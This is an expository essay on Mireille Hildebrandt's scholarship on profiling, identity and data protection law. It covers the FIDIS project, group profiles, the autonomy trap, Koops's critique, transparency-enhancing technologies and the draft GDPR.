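# Mireille Hildebrandt on profiling and data protection law

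## What Hildebrandt means by profiling

Mireille Hildebrandt (born 1958) is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who studies how law, and the people it protects, are affected when computers sort people by patterns in data. According to the analyst firm KuppingerCole's biography of her, she earned a law degree at Leiden and a doctorate in the philosophy of criminal law at Rotterdam. She began research at Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2002 and in 2011 took up an additional chair at Radboud University Nijmegen, where she worked among computer scientists. Her research group in Brussels, LSTS (Law, Science, Technology and Society), now lists her as an emeritus professor.

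### A research network and its book

Hildebrandt developed her account of profiling in Future of Identity in the Information Society (FIDIS), an EU-funded network of 24 research institutes. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the project ran from April 2004 to June 2009, and the LSTS team led its work on profiling, which Hildebrandt coordinated. Researchers from 11 partner institutions contributed to FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices* (2005), which the network called D7.2. Hildebrandt wrote its chapter of working definitions.

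*Implications of profiling practices on democracy and rule of law*, a later report from the network, combines a main text by Hildebrandt, Gutwirth and De Hert with replies by four colleagues from London, Athens, Kiel and Tilburg. Hildebrandt and Gutwirth (2008) used the same format in *Profiling the European Citizen*, a volume of 17 chapters that they presented as the "academic validation" of the FIDIS work on profiling. Part one covers what profiling is, from algorithms to recognising people by their gait or typing. Part two covers applications, including location services, loyalty cards, credit scoring and the detection of employee fraud. Part three covers democracy and the rule of law.

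Most chapters end with a reply from someone in another discipline. Jean Paul van Bendegem, a philosopher and mathematician, replies to the computer scientists on algorithms and asks how a program should handle contradictory instructions. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops and Kevin Warwick, who works in cybernetics, reply to Hildebrandt's chapter on identity. Several of the respondents belonged to FIDIS, so the exchanges are closer to debate among colleagues than to outside review.

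### The law of the time

When Hildebrandt began this work, the main EU law on the subject was Directive 95/46/EC, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. It applied to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The data controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, such as a bank, a supermarket chain or a tax office. Controllers had duties, such as specifying the purpose of processing in advance, and data subjects had rights, such as access to their data.

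The Directive applies only to data linked to a person. A customer's repayment history is plainly personal data, but a statistical finding that people in some postcodes default more often than others is not obviously about anybody, particularly if the lender removed the names before running the analysis. Hildebrandt (2006) argued in *Profiling* that once a lender ties the finding to an identifiable applicant, as in credit scoring, it may become personal data and the Directive may apply again. A definition of profiling that began with personal data would therefore leave out the earlier stage, which interested her most.

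### Building the definition

In her chapter of the 2005 report, Hildebrandt defines a profile as a "set of correlated data" used to identify and represent a data subject, which she takes to include organisations and things as well as people. Because the data must be correlated, a file of unrelated facts about someone is not a profile until a pattern connects them.

Profiling means constructing profiles, applying them to people, or both. Data mining can produce a profile of likely defaulters without anyone refusing a loan, and a clerk can apply that profile without knowing how it was made. In practice the two overlap, because a system that applies a profile also learns from cases that don't fit and adjusts the profile, often in real time. A later Council of Europe text, which cites D7.2, also defines profiling to cover both. It treats profiling as a process whose last stage is inferring new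 facts about a particular person. Many people use the word only for that stage. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, defines profiling more narrowly, tying it to personal data.

The limits of the concept are less clear. A contribution to FIDIS's report on democracy discusses an organisation that derives a rule from a profile and then discards the profile. For example, an insurer's analysts might find that people who earn under €5,000 a year rarely buy, and the insurer might then tell its staff not to send those people a brochure. The contributor doubted that the staff would be profiling, since the organisation had already used the profile. Hildebrandt's definition seems to cover them, because they still sort people into a category derived from correlated data.

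Hildebrandt's main distinction is between group profiles and personalised profiles. A personalised profile describes one individual, for instance by typing rhythm, which can identify a person each time they go online even if nobody knows their name. A group profile describes a category of people. The group may be a real community, such as a school class or a congregation, but data mining mostly yields categories whose members don't know each other, such as left-handed people or people with a raised risk of breast cancer. The distinction is not sharp, because analysts can mine many personalised profiles to make a group profile, and a group profile can become so specific that it fits hardly more than one person.

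Neither kind is the person. Hildebrandt calls profiles "inherently reductive", since they can contain only what a computer can record, and she warns against confusing the identity that a profiler constructs with a person's own sense of self. (What that confusion may do to people is the matter of her account of harm.)

The last element of the definition is purpose. The FIDIS summary describes profiling as an assessment of the data subject's risks and opportunities, which allows providers to tune their services. But Hildebrandt argues in her chapter that the organisation paying for the profiling will put its own interests first where interests conflict. Profiling therefore aims at risks and opportunities *for the data user*, inferred from those of the person profiled. For example, a lender estimates an applicant's chance of unemployment to work out its own chance of a loss.

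### From a bank's records to a report to the authorities

Data mining is one step in a longer process that computer scientists call knowledge discovery in databases. The model of this process has six steps, and FIDIS takes its example from Ana Canhoto and James Backhouse, who studied how banks look for money laundering.

1. The bank records transactions. Only what enters the database counts from here on, and wrong or missing entries lead to false alarms and missed cases later.
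2. Staff link the transactions to the clients who made them. One transfer shows little, but a client's run of transfers may show a good deal. Anonymity defeats this step, and pseudonyms limit it to whatever a client does under the same pseudonym.
3. An algorithm searches for patterns. The simplest is a linear correlation, of the form "A occurs in 93% of the cases in which B occurs". Analysts then test whether the pattern picks out transactions that deserve suspicion.
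4. People interpret the result in its context, including the legal thresholds above which a bank must report.
5. The bank decides whether to report the client. Experienced staff carry a mental prototype of a launderer, which helps them until it goes stale.
6. The profile goes to work in a society with norms of its own. Attitudes to corruption and banking secrecy differ between European countries, and so does what people there find suspicious.

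Such systems usually flag too many clients, and staff must check the results by hand. A bank could narrow the profile, but then it would miss real cases and risk a fine. In the United Kingdom, failure to disclose a suspicion has been punishable by prison since 2002. The case fits Hildebrandt's point about purpose because the bank adjusts the profile to limit its own legal risk, while innocent clients bear the consequences of its errors.

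Steps 3 to 5 also show how much human judgement the process needs. Hildebrandt's 2006 article gives the example of an algorithm that finds a correlation between a certain gait and certain learning disabilities. Specialists in learning disabilities must then decide whether the correlation means anything. But she expected ambient intelligence to reduce this human role. Ambient intelligence was a vision, current around 2000 to 2010, of surroundings that sense people and adapt to them without being asked. Cameras, sensors and tags on objects would record movement and temperature, and the room would set the heating, or respond to a health need, before its occupant had formed a wish. Most of the data would be trivial. Profiling would find the few patterns that mattered, which is why Hildebrandt called it the "enabling technology" of ambient intelligence. Specialists would be too slow for an environment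 that adjusts in real time, so machines would have to interpret the patterns as well. IBM compared this to the nervous system, which regulates body temperature without needing a person's consent.

### When the average fits nobody

Group profiles can mislead about individual members, as Anton Vedder of Tilburg explained in his section of the FIDIS report. A distributive profile is true of every member of the group, as being unmarried is true of every bachelor. Most group profiles are non-distributive, which means they are true of the group on average but not of every member. For example, a profile that gives a 30% chance of dying before the age of 30 is distributive if each member has that chance, but non-distributive if 30% is only the average of the members' differing chances.

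Hildebrandt uses medical examples to show that a group's probability may not apply to each member. In the 2006 article she imagines a profile in which people with blue eyes and red hair have an 88% probability of a skin disease. A particular blue-eyed redhead may have a different probability, because age, sunlight, diet and skin lotions may matter too. She has made the same point about Parkinson's disease, with an example in which the group's average risk is 67% but one member's risk is 5%.

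An invented breakdown, not Hildebrandt's, shows how both figures can hold. Take 100 people, of whom 20 have a risk of 5% and 80 a risk of 82.5%:

$$\frac{20 \times 5\% + 80 \times 82.5\%}{100} = 67\%$$

The average of 67% is correct, but nobody in the group has that risk. An insurer who charges everyone for a 67% risk grossly overcharges the 20 and undercharges the 80.

The 5% is also open to question, though, because no one can observe an individual's probability directly. A doctor who puts someone's risk at 5% has placed her in a narrower group, perhaps by age or family history, and risk may vary within that group too. So the contrast between the group's average and the member's true risk is partly a contrast between a coarse profile and a finer one. This doesn't undermine Hildebrandt's practical rule that, without additional information, no one may presume that a group profile fits a given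 member. When a decision with serious consequences rests on that presumption, she calls it illegitimate discrimination.

A later journal article, *The Epistemology of Non-distributive Profiles*, disputes the common view that misclassification is the heart of the problem, and offers an analysis in which the fallibility of such profiles is no longer central. The invented group lends this some support. If the insurer learned to tell the 20 from the 80, most of the error would disappear, but the 80 would still face a high premium on grounds they may neither know nor control, and they would need a basis for complaint other than error. Vedder had already looked for one in fairness, equality and non-discrimination, because he found it hard to see how a statement that is not straightforwardly true of any member could infringe that member's privacy.

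### How new is this knowledge?

In *Defining Profiling: A New Type of Knowledge?*, her opening chapter in the book's first part, Hildebrandt (2008) makes a three-part argument that profiling is a new type of knowledge.

An ordinary database query answers a question somebody thought of, such as how many customers in a postcode defaulted last year, whereas data mining can find patterns nobody thought to look for. A social scientist traditionally starts with a hypothesis and tests it carefully on a sample, because surveys and interviews cost money. In data mining the hypothesis comes out of the data, and the analyst can rerun the search cheaply whenever new data arrive. The analyst also need not look for a cause, because the organisation acts on a correlation if it is predictive. FIDIS cites genetic profiling, where a link between genes and a disease prompts people to promote testing although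 no one knows the causal chain.

The 2005 report is not quite consistent on this last point. A passage on interpretation says that data mining reveals the causal relationships behind patterns, but the comparison with social science says that the results don't prove any causal relationships. Hildebrandt's later work also holds that they don't. Her position on representation changed too. Her 2005 definition has profiles "represent" people, but the FIDIS report on democracy describes them as non-representational knowledge, which serves to predict behaviour rather than describe a state of affairs. The report compares this to an animal's flight from the smell and footsteps of a hunter, a reaction that makes sense even when no hunter is there.

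Hildebrandt herself gives many of the reasons for doubting that profiling is new. Long before computers, detectives drew up profiles of unknown suspects, psychologists of personality disorders, and recruiters of the successful candidate. Automated profiling still relies on professionals to design the algorithms and judge the output. Hildebrandt quotes a director of the supermarket Tesco's loyalty card, who admitted to relying on "intuition and creativity as well as statistical know-how". Ordinary stereotyping works on the same principle as a non-distributive profile, since people who say that smokers get lung cancer know that many do not. Following the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, she calls such statements non-universal generalisations and thinks that nobody could get through a day without them. She also treats profiling as something every organism does when it picks out risks and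 opportunities in its surroundings.

On Hildebrandt's account, machine profiling differs from human stereotyping because the people profiled usually cannot examine the profile. People can become aware of their own stereotypes, argue about them and drop them.

The claim about causes is the weakest of the three claims to novelty. Insurers used correlations to price life insurance for generations before data mining existed, and a recruiter's hunch about good candidates is not a causal theory. The claim that hypotheses come out of the data also needs qualifying, because FIDIS concedes that in practice an expert usually suggests which fields to search, to limit meaningless correlations. It is harder to find an older practice that easily uncovers unforeseen patterns in records of what people did, without those people having access to the patterns.

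### Against "n = all"

In their book *Big Data*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued that large datasets let researchers stop worrying about samples, because the sample (n) now equals the whole population (all). Hildebrandt (2013) rejected this in *Slaves to Big Data. Or Are We?* She argued that before anyone can count things, someone must decide which things to treat as the same. People have to translate life into machine-readable data, they could always have translated it differently, and their choices affect what an algorithm will find. She concluded that data are never raw and that n therefore never equals all.

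Hildebrandt illustrates this with website testing. A shop shows half its visitors one page layout and half another, and logs every visitor's clicks and purchases. No visitor is missing from the data, but treating clicks and purchases as a full account of what the visitors were doing is already an interpretation. She also reports a more modest claim, which her argument does not contradict, that a very large n reduces the uncertainty of generalising from a sample to a population. But more records of the wrong thing do not correct a bad translation of behaviour into data.

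Hildebrandt is partly correcting herself here. The 2005 FIDIS report listed as one of the novelties of data mining that its results were "not extrapolated but taken to cover the entire field", which is close to "n = all". The same report also warned against mistaking data for the facts they represent, and Hildebrandt built on that warning in 2013.

Five years later she turned from the data to the design of the systems. *Preregistration of machine learning research design. Against P-hacking* (Hildebrandt, 2018) is a short "provocation" in *Being Profiled* (edited by Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues, 2018), a ten-year sequel to the 2008 book. The title plays on p-hacking, which means trying one statistical analysis after another until some result looks significant. Her capital P stands for the performance metric, the measure developers use to score a machine-learning system. If a system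 reaches 67% accuracy on one metric and 98% on another, its makers will be tempted to advertise the 98%.

The essay also revises the older account of where hypotheses come from. A learning algorithm chooses among mathematical functions within a range set by the developer. The hypotheses therefore come, at least initially, from a human being, and the data serve to test them. There is still no explanation of why a successful function works.

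Hildebrandt illustrates the danger with a system for predicting death from pneumonia that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It rated patients with asthma, heart disease or chest pain as low-risk. Those patients did well in the records because hospitals knew they were in danger and watched them closely. The system was highly accurate on its dataset but would have been dangerous in use.

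Hildebrandt proposes that anyone who puts a machine-learning application on the market should first register its research design, including updates, so that outsiders can contest claims about its safety and decisions based on it. Preregistration would expose a metric that the makers picked after seeing the scores. It is less clear that preregistration would have caught the pneumonia error. Researchers found that error because they could see which factors lowered a patient's score. A developer could register a design in full and still train an opaque system on the same misleading records, so the example is a better argument for models that people can inspect.

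Hofman and colleagues later turned the idea into a lightweight template for researchers in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), and tried it out in a qualitative study with machine-learning researchers. They were concerned about biased estimates of how well a model predicts. Hildebrandt, by contrast, wanted a legal duty on sellers and suggested including it in the EU's Machinery Directive.

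## What profiling can do to people

Hildebrandt's main worry about profiling would remain even if every profile were accurate. She argues that profiles applied without people's knowledge can influence how they come to see themselves, and that constitutional democracy depends on citizens who can form and revise their own identity. She made this argument in FIDIS's 2005 report *Implications of profiling practices on democracy*, which includes four replies. Bert-Jaap Koops, also one of the report's internal reviewers, wrote a sceptical reply in which he asked for evidence. He and Hildebrandt later wrote an article together.

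### From the rule of law to the sense of self

Hildebrandt's argument for FIDIS begins with early modern kings, who governed by enacting laws. Their judges depended on them, so the law was a tool of whoever ruled. In her account, the rule of law came later, once judges were independent and citizens had rights to use against the state. It can decay, and she compares maintaining it to rebuilding a boat at sea, with no dockyard in which to start again.

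Her first premise is that such a state depends on people who can decide who they are and what they want, and who can change their minds. A vote is of little use to people who can't do this. Koops accepts the premise, calling the sense of self a significant and perhaps crucial part of democracy.

The second premise is that people need two kinds of freedom to form an identity, a distinction Hildebrandt borrows from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative freedom is the absence of unreasonable constraints, and positive freedom is being able to pursue one's own aims and take part in public decisions. People find out who they are by dealing with others, and they need room to withdraw and reconsider.

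Third, profiles can undermine both freedoms when people don't know about them. Hildebrandt accepts that habit governs most of what people do. She sees autonomy as the ability to bring a habit to mind, examine it and drop it, which requires access to whatever is shaping the habit. A profile that determines which prices, offers or news people see shapes their habits out of their view, through constraints that she says work "under the skin". Her examples are supermarket discounts based on inferred preferences and political campaigns that address voters differently.

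She concludes that privacy must mean more than hiding data. Following Philip Agre and Marc Rotenberg, she defines it as freedom from unreasonable constraints on building one's identity. Hiding data doesn't secure that freedom, because an organisation can mine a group profile from other people's data and apply it to someone who has disclosed very little. She also considers privacy a public good. If democracy needs citizens who think for themselves, everyone loses when those citizens become easier to steer, so privacy is not something each person can simply trade away for a discount or more security.

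The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. It is plausible that profiles *can* steer people, but how often and how strongly they do is an empirical question, and the other premises have no bearing on it.

### Idem and ipse

Hildebrandt takes her terms for identity from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur. *Idem* identity (Latin for "the same") is sameness and continuity as seen from outside. A bank checks this kind of identity when it confirms that a caller is the person who opened the account. *Ipse* identity ("self") is a person's own sense of being someone. They are two perspectives on one person, and each affects the other. A boy whose teachers all treat him as bad at mathematics may come to think of himself that way, or he may set out to prove them wrong.

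A profile is a third-person description, so it belongs entirely to idem. Hildebrandt is concerned with how it comes to shape ipse. When shops, insurers and websites treat a woman as a certain type, she has the experiences of that type, and she builds her sense of self partly from them. The boy knows what his teachers think of him and can push back, but the woman may not know that anyone has classified her.

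### The smoker who was about to quit

Hildebrandt illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario and invented figures. A woman's online behaviour matches a profile that indicates a 67% chance that she is a smoker on the verge of quitting. A second profile predicts an 80% chance that she won't quit if she gets free cigarettes with her online groceries and sees news items linking smoking to less dementia. In this scenario, tobacco companies may have commissioned the research and may act on it.

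The smoker may well know that the grocery site records her purchases, but not that she fits the pattern of a person about to quit, or that cigarettes and reassuring news tend to stop such people from quitting. Someone has inferred both from records like hers, most of them other people's. Hildebrandt calls this a knowledge asymmetry. A right to see her own data would not remove it, because those data need not include either prediction.

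The legal scholar Tal Zarsky had already called this an "autonomy trap". Because people do not know which profiles others apply to them, they can be led into choices they would not otherwise make. Hildebrandt compares the method to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, since it bypasses the smoker's reasons. An ordinary advertisement also tries to influence her, but she can see that it is an advertisement. She would probably read the dementia story differently if she knew why it had reached her.

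The figure of 80% does not show how much the campaign achieves, though. For that one needs the share of such smokers who would have carried on anyway, here called *b*:

$$\text{effect of the campaign} = 80\% - b$$

If half would have carried on smoking regardless, the campaign keeps another 30 in every 100 smoking. If 78% would have, it keeps another two. Hildebrandt gives no value for this share, *b*. Her example doesn't need one to show how a trap could work, but anyone who wants to know whether profiling changes lives does. The 67% also matters, because about 33 of every 100 people the company picks out for free cigarettes are not smokers on the verge of quitting, and some may not smoke at all.

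### Koops asks for the damage

Koops begins his reply by asking which kind of profiling is supposed to cause harm. He separates collecting data, making profiles and using them, and then divides the uses further. A shop may offer something to a group or to one person, with a discount or a surcharge, and an organisation may grant or refuse a request that matters a little or a great deal. He argues that only the use of a profile has consequences for people, and that serious ones probably arise only when an organisation applies a profile to a request that is vital to the person making it. He found neither convincing examples nor figures in the main texts to show that profiling does more serious harm than this, or that it differs in kind from the profiling of earlier ages.

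This scheme grades decisions one at a time. That works for a refused mortgage, but less well for the thousands of small adjustments that worry Hildebrandt, none of which is vital.

His next objection, in FIDIS, is that data hardly affect privacy if they stay in a computer and never become known to anyone who makes decisions about other people. If a decision-maker does learn something irrelevant and holds it against an applicant, he thinks the wrong lies in the unfair judgement, and he would look to anti-discrimination law to address it. He also thought privacy "doomed anyway", because technology was eroding it and people did not seem to mind. His test of whether a decision-maker knows the data works less well now that software can refuse a loan without anybody thinking about the applicant. His point about fairness does not depend on that test, because an applicant refused on irrelevant grounds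 has the same complaint whether a clerk or a program refused her.

He then argues that data protection law rests on the outdated assumption that the way to prevent misuse is to prevent processing. Organisations collect and combine data on a large scale regardless of the law, so he wants the law to focus on how they use data and to hold them to a standard of common decency. They should use data that are correct, up to date and relevant, keep the data secure, and treat people properly when acting on the data.

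Koops's objection about ipse identity, the sense of self, bears most directly on Hildebrandt's argument. He points out that a profiler asks whether this is the right person and whether she fits the profile. Both questions concern her idem identity and not her inner life. He sees two ways to show that profiling nevertheless damages the sense of self. One is a sound survey in which a significant part of the population feels restricted by profiling, though he doubts that any survey would find this. The other is a set of everyday examples in which people have good reason to think profiling hampers them. Even then, someone would have to compare the effect with that of everything else that shapes a person, such as genes, schooling, friends and a mother's job.

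The survey would be a poor test of Hildebrandt's claim because she is worried about steering that people don't notice, and they won't report feeling restricted by it. The demand for examples and a comparison is harder to dismiss.

Koops also thought the report one-sided about power. By 2005 consumers could compare prices across a whole region from their desks, and guests could review hotels, so owners had to be friendly to everyone, not only the Michelin inspector. Bloggers made local governments watch what people wrote about them. He called this counter-profiling. In FIDIS he hypothesised that technology shifts power in both directions, and he intended to study the net effect. He did not claim that counter-profiling cancelled out profiling by the powerful.

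### The reply

Gutwirth and Hildebrandt replied with some irritation in the report's conclusions. They accused Koops of "nice demagogy" for suggesting that they found profiling repellent, and FIDIS records that they denied considering it good or bad in itself.

The collection and use stages of profiling overlap in practice. Large stores of data also shift power towards whoever can search them, even before anyone misuses the data, so a law that applied only after misuse would not address that shift.

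They were equally firm about decency, writing that societies invented the rule of law because people cannot count on the decency of those in power and would rather have the means to defend themselves. Koops had asked for adequate enforcement of his decency norms, so his position is closer to theirs than they made it look. The difference is that a citizen can invoke a right herself, but relies on the organisation or a regulator to uphold a duty of decency. They welcomed counter-profiling but doubted that it would work without support from law and technology.

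They offered little evidence. Their reply in FIDIS was that Koops had not made his own case that profiling brings nothing new, and that theory does not rule out empirical research and can guide it. Both points are fair, but neither is an example of a damaged sense of self. Another respondent, Angelos Yannopoulos, sided with Hildebrandt and thought that profiling's effect on the self made Big Brother look tame, but he gave no data to support this judgement.

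Another threat described in the conclusions is that people behave differently when they know that someone will process the traces they leave. This effect occurs only when people are aware of the processing, whereas the autonomy trap requires that they are not. Telling people about profiling could therefore free the smoker but make other people more cautious about what they read or buy. Researchers would have to measure the two effects separately.

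### Four vulnerabilities

In a 2010 article on legal protection in a world of ambient intelligence, Hildebrandt and Koops describe four ways profiling leaves people vulnerable.

Profilers may put people in the wrong category. Non-distributive profiles are one cause, and rarity is another. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 100,000 clients launder money, and that a profile catches 90% of launderers while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 launderers and 999 innocent clients, so more than nine in ten of the people under suspicion have done nothing. (These figures are made up for the purpose.)

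People may also lose privacy and autonomy, as the smoker does.

The third vulnerability is discrimination, which can be hard to see when trivial data stand in for sensitive data. An insurer that is not allowed to ask about an illness might find that buyers of some harmless product tend to have that illness, and charge them more. Bart Custers, a scholar of data mining and law, calls this masking. A customer who looked through the insurer's data would find grocery purchases but no medical records.

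The last is a lack of due process, which is a fair chance to learn the grounds of a decision and to answer them. The two authors use an example from the American legal scholar Daniel Steinbock, in which a computer blocks someone's library account. Little is at stake, which makes the problem easy to see. Unless the borrower can find out why and get somebody to reconsider, she cannot contest the decision. The same would be true if the computer had put her on a list of suspects.

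Three of the four vulnerabilities listed in the joint article fit what Koops had written five years earlier, in 2005. Discrimination and lack of due process are forms of unfair treatment, and wrong categorisation breaks his rule that data should be correct and relevant. The exception is privacy and autonomy, because he had then advised readers to disregard privacy in this connection. He had also found no evidence for the claim about the sense of self, which the list does not include as a separate vulnerability. The list looks like a compromise in which Hildebrandt kept autonomy but gave up a separate entry for the sense of self, though a joint article can't show which author conceded what.

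### The incomputable self

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) kept that claim but reworked it for machine learning, with a new account of why no profile can capture ipse identity.

Hildebrandt takes the core of her argument from the social philosopher George Herbert Mead. When I look at myself, I see a "me", an object with features. I don't see the "I" that is looking, and if I try to look at it, it becomes another "me". Data describe people in the third person, so they can describe a "me" but never the "I". Hildebrandt adds that people act on guesses about what others expect of them, knowing that the others are guessing too, so the way someone addresses me never settles how I will respond. She also takes the idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new, from Hannah Arendt.

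Hildebrandt calls the self "incomputable" because there is always another way to turn a life into data, so the same person has several computed versions. This extends her case against "n = all" to the self. She holds that people exercise their agency by finding their way among these versions, and that an environment that imposes one of them reduces their agency. Her use of "incomputable" differs from the established one in computer science, where it describes a problem for which no single algorithm always gives the correct yes-or-no answer.

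The article also separates manipulation from accuracy. Hildebrandt argues that what matters is how organisations rearrange people's surroundings in the belief that their inferences are correct. She builds on Agre's idea of "capture", which holds that computer systems change the activities they track, because people first have to reorganise those activities so that a computer can track them. People who live among such systems may adapt by adopting the systems' logic, and she calls the result a "shrinking of the inner self".

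The separation works better for some harms than for others. If a jobs site wrongly classifies a man as unambitious, it still never shows him the better vacancies. But if the second profile of the smoker were wrong, the tobacco company would have wasted its cigarettes. Profiling can narrow someone's options without a good prediction, but it needs one to identify the means most likely to persuade her.

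Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic" machine learning. She takes the word from democratic theory, where Chantal Mouffe and others treat continuing disagreement as a strength of democracy. It also plays on "agnostic", as in the mistaken view that algorithms are free of human bias. Hildebrandt would have said "adversarial", but security researchers were already using that term. She starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, under which a program learns if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with experience. People choose the task, the measure and the data that serve as experience. Mitchell also points out that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it hasn't seen. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, and Hildebrandt wants people to argue about which bias, and whose, a system should have. Companies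 and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore alternative ways of modelling the same person or event and make them available, and those affected would have a say in the design.

Hildebrandt discusses COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. She traces this to a design choice, since nobody had given the system the task of evening out that error. Different definitions of fairness can also be incompatible, so technical improvements cannot remove the need to choose between them. An agonistic procedure looks most useful here, because people disagree and those on the losing side have arguments to make. It would help the smoker less, because she cannot contest a model she has never heard of. Hildebrandt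 also does not explain in the article how to choose between rival models when a court needs one answer.

The article does not meet Koops's demand for evidence. Its central prediction is that overdependence on computational decisions "may" shrink the inner self. Hildebrandt's real case is Cambridge Analytica, the firm that obtained data from some 50 million Facebook profiles for use in the American election of 2016. She takes the affair to show that a platform built to produce clicks for advertisers can also produce votes. It shows that a company had the data and meant to use them that way, but not that it changed many votes, and even a changed vote would not show that the voter's sense of self had changed. She also cites a 2015 study by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson of how search engines might sway elections. That is closer to the research Koops wanted, but it concerns how the ranking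 of search results affects voters' preferences, not how profiling affects identity.

Even if no dataset can contain the "I", researchers can record what people choose and how they describe themselves, so the philosophy doesn't justify the lack of evidence. Battaglia and Grossklags argue in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development* that social media platforms turn what users merely imply about themselves into explicit declarations of identity, which conflicts with the users' ability to determine who they are. An experiment could test this worry by giving some users, chosen at random, a feed based on their profiles and others one that isn't. If Hildebrandt is right, after some months the first group should describe themselves more as their profiles do, and be less inclined to try anything the profiles did not predict.

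## The right to know how one is profiled

The smoker doesn't know what others have inferred about her or how they plan to use it. Hildebrandt proposes a right to find out which profiles organisations may apply to a person and what the likely consequences are. She argued for this right mainly between 2007 and 2013, and always expected it to need supporting software to work.

### Why hiding data is not enough

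A woman who has guarded her data for years, paying in cash, carrying no loyalty cards and browsing under pseudonyms, can still be profiled when she applies for a mortgage. The lender asks for her age, occupation, postcode and time in her present job, and knows almost nothing else about her. But its analysts have mined the repayment records of several hundred thousand other borrowers for a profile of people who fall behind, and her four answers are enough to match her to it. The knowledge used against her came from other people's data, and she can't withhold the answers if she wants the loan.

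Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) hide or disguise personal data, for example by replacing names with pseudonyms. In March 2007 the European Commission backed them as a way to reduce the privacy risks of RFID, the radio tags used to identify objects at a distance. Hildebrandt wanted to keep PETs, but she argued in 2008 that they cover only part of the problem. A person who is profiled also needs to see the profile, and hiding her own data won't show it to her. Hiding data also leaves gaps that make profiles worse, so surroundings that adapt to people adapt badly.

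Hildebrandt also didn't think that people should be able to sell their data, as Lawrence Lessig and some other American scholars had proposed. Drawing on the privacy scholar Paul Schwartz, she expected such a market to fail because sellers don't know what buyers can infer. A mortgage applicant might sell her postcode for a few euros without realising that it would add thousands to the cost of her loan.

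On Hildebrandt's reading, the law at the time let the applicant ask to see her own credit score, but not necessarily the group profile behind it. That profile is not about her in the Directive's sense, and the lender may guard it as a trade secret. In *Who is Profiling Who?*, Hildebrandt (2009) called the result "invisible visibility". Profilers can see a person's likely health risks or earning capacity without her knowing. Neither the law nor the design of smart surroundings gave her the tools to find out.

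### Two ways of finding out

Hildebrandt called the missing tools transparency-enhancing technologies (TETs). In February 2008, FIDIS held the *Kick-off Workshop on biometric behavioural profiling and Transparency Enhancing Technologies* in Brussels to prepare for its report on TETs, D7.12. In *A Survey on Transparency Tools for Enhancing Privacy*, Hedbom (2009) quotes FIDIS's provisional definition, which covers legal rights as well as software and distinguishes two types of TET.

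- Type A gives people access to data processing, so that knowledge passes "from data controller to data subjects".
- Type B lets people "counter profile the smart environment". They watch how it behaves and guess which group profiles their data match, and what that may mean for them.

With a Type A tool, the mortgage applicant could open a page on the lender's site and read that it has matched her to a profile of tenants who changed jobs within the past year, that 9% of them default, and that this adds 1.5 percentage points to her interest rate. (These figures are invented, like those that follow.)

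With a Type B tool, she would not need the lender's help. The software would request quotes from the lender's website, changing one answer at a time. If a postcode across the river cuts the rate from 6.5% to 5%, she learns that postcode affects the rate, which the lender may never have intended to tell her and a PET would not show her.

Counter-profiling yields only guesses, though. If the form has ten yes-or-no questions, there are

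$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible applications. Changing one answer at a time takes 11 quotes, but it can miss combinations, for instance if the lender penalises a recent job change only among tenants in certain postcodes. Software that pooled the quotes of many applicants would do better, but then the applicants would have to share their data with whoever ran it.

Hedbom, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, found the FIDIS definition too narrow because people also want to know simpler things, such as who holds their data and why. He kept counter-profiling in his own definition and added that someone else, such as a data protection officer, might use the tools on a person's behalf. He also warned that transparency tools can endanger privacy. A page that shows the applicant everything also shows it to anyone who can impersonate her, and some tools require the service to keep extensive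 logs of what it did with people's data.

Hedbom also compares tools by how much the user must trust the organisation that holds the data. Counter-profiling looks better than access on this measure, because the applicant can check the lender's quotes herself, whereas with access she must largely trust the lender's account of its own profiles.

### Ambient Law

Hildebrandt doubted that legal rights alone would change much. Data protection authorities lacked the staff to check what organisations did, and organisations seemed to inform people only when publicity forced them to. Her example was the banking network SWIFT, through which data on European bank transfers had reached the US Treasury.

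She and Koops therefore proposed building legal protection into the technology itself, an idea they called Ambient Law. FIDIS devoted a report to it, *A Vision of Ambient Law*. Modern law depends on print, with legislatures publishing texts that people read and argue about. That works badly in surroundings that constantly adjust themselves, because nobody can consult a statute every time something changes. Under Ambient Law, the devices would provide some of the protection. A sensor in the home might be unable to pass health data to an insurer, for instance, and a phone might show its owner a profile at the moment somebody used that profile.

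Rules built into technology are hard to dispute. A driver can break a written speed limit on the way to a hospital and explain herself to a judge afterwards, but she would have no such choice in a car that cannot exceed the limit. Ambient Law therefore requires that people be able to challenge the embedded rules in court. FIDIS compared this to the paradox of the *Rechtsstaat*, the state under the rule of law, in which citizens contest the state's actions before courts that share the state's authority. Similarly, technology that enforces a rule would have to give people the means to contest that rule.

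For a loan, this could mean a record of the rule that the software applied and a person with the power to overrule it. It is less clear what it would mean for thousands of small adjustments that are over before anyone notices them. The more basic difficulty was that nobody had yet developed the technology for a right of access to profiles, as FIDIS conceded.

### A clause in the draft regulation

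In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the regulation that became the GDPR. Its novelties included a right to be forgotten, which would let people have their data erased, and a right to data portability, which would let them take their data to another service. In *The Dawn of a Critical Transparency Right for the Profiling Era*, Hildebrandt (2012) thought the most revolutionary change was instead the right to be informed about the potential consequences of being profiled. Article 20(4) of the draft required controllers to tell people that such processing existed and what its "envisaged effects" on them were.

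Hildebrandt's ranking follows from her argument about hidden data. Erasure and portability both concern data about the person who invokes the right. If the mortgage applicant had her old records erased, the profile mined from other borrowers would remain. If she took her data to a second lender, that lender could apply its own profile. Knowing the consequences would let her respond: she might wait until she had been in her job for a year, or dispute the refusal.

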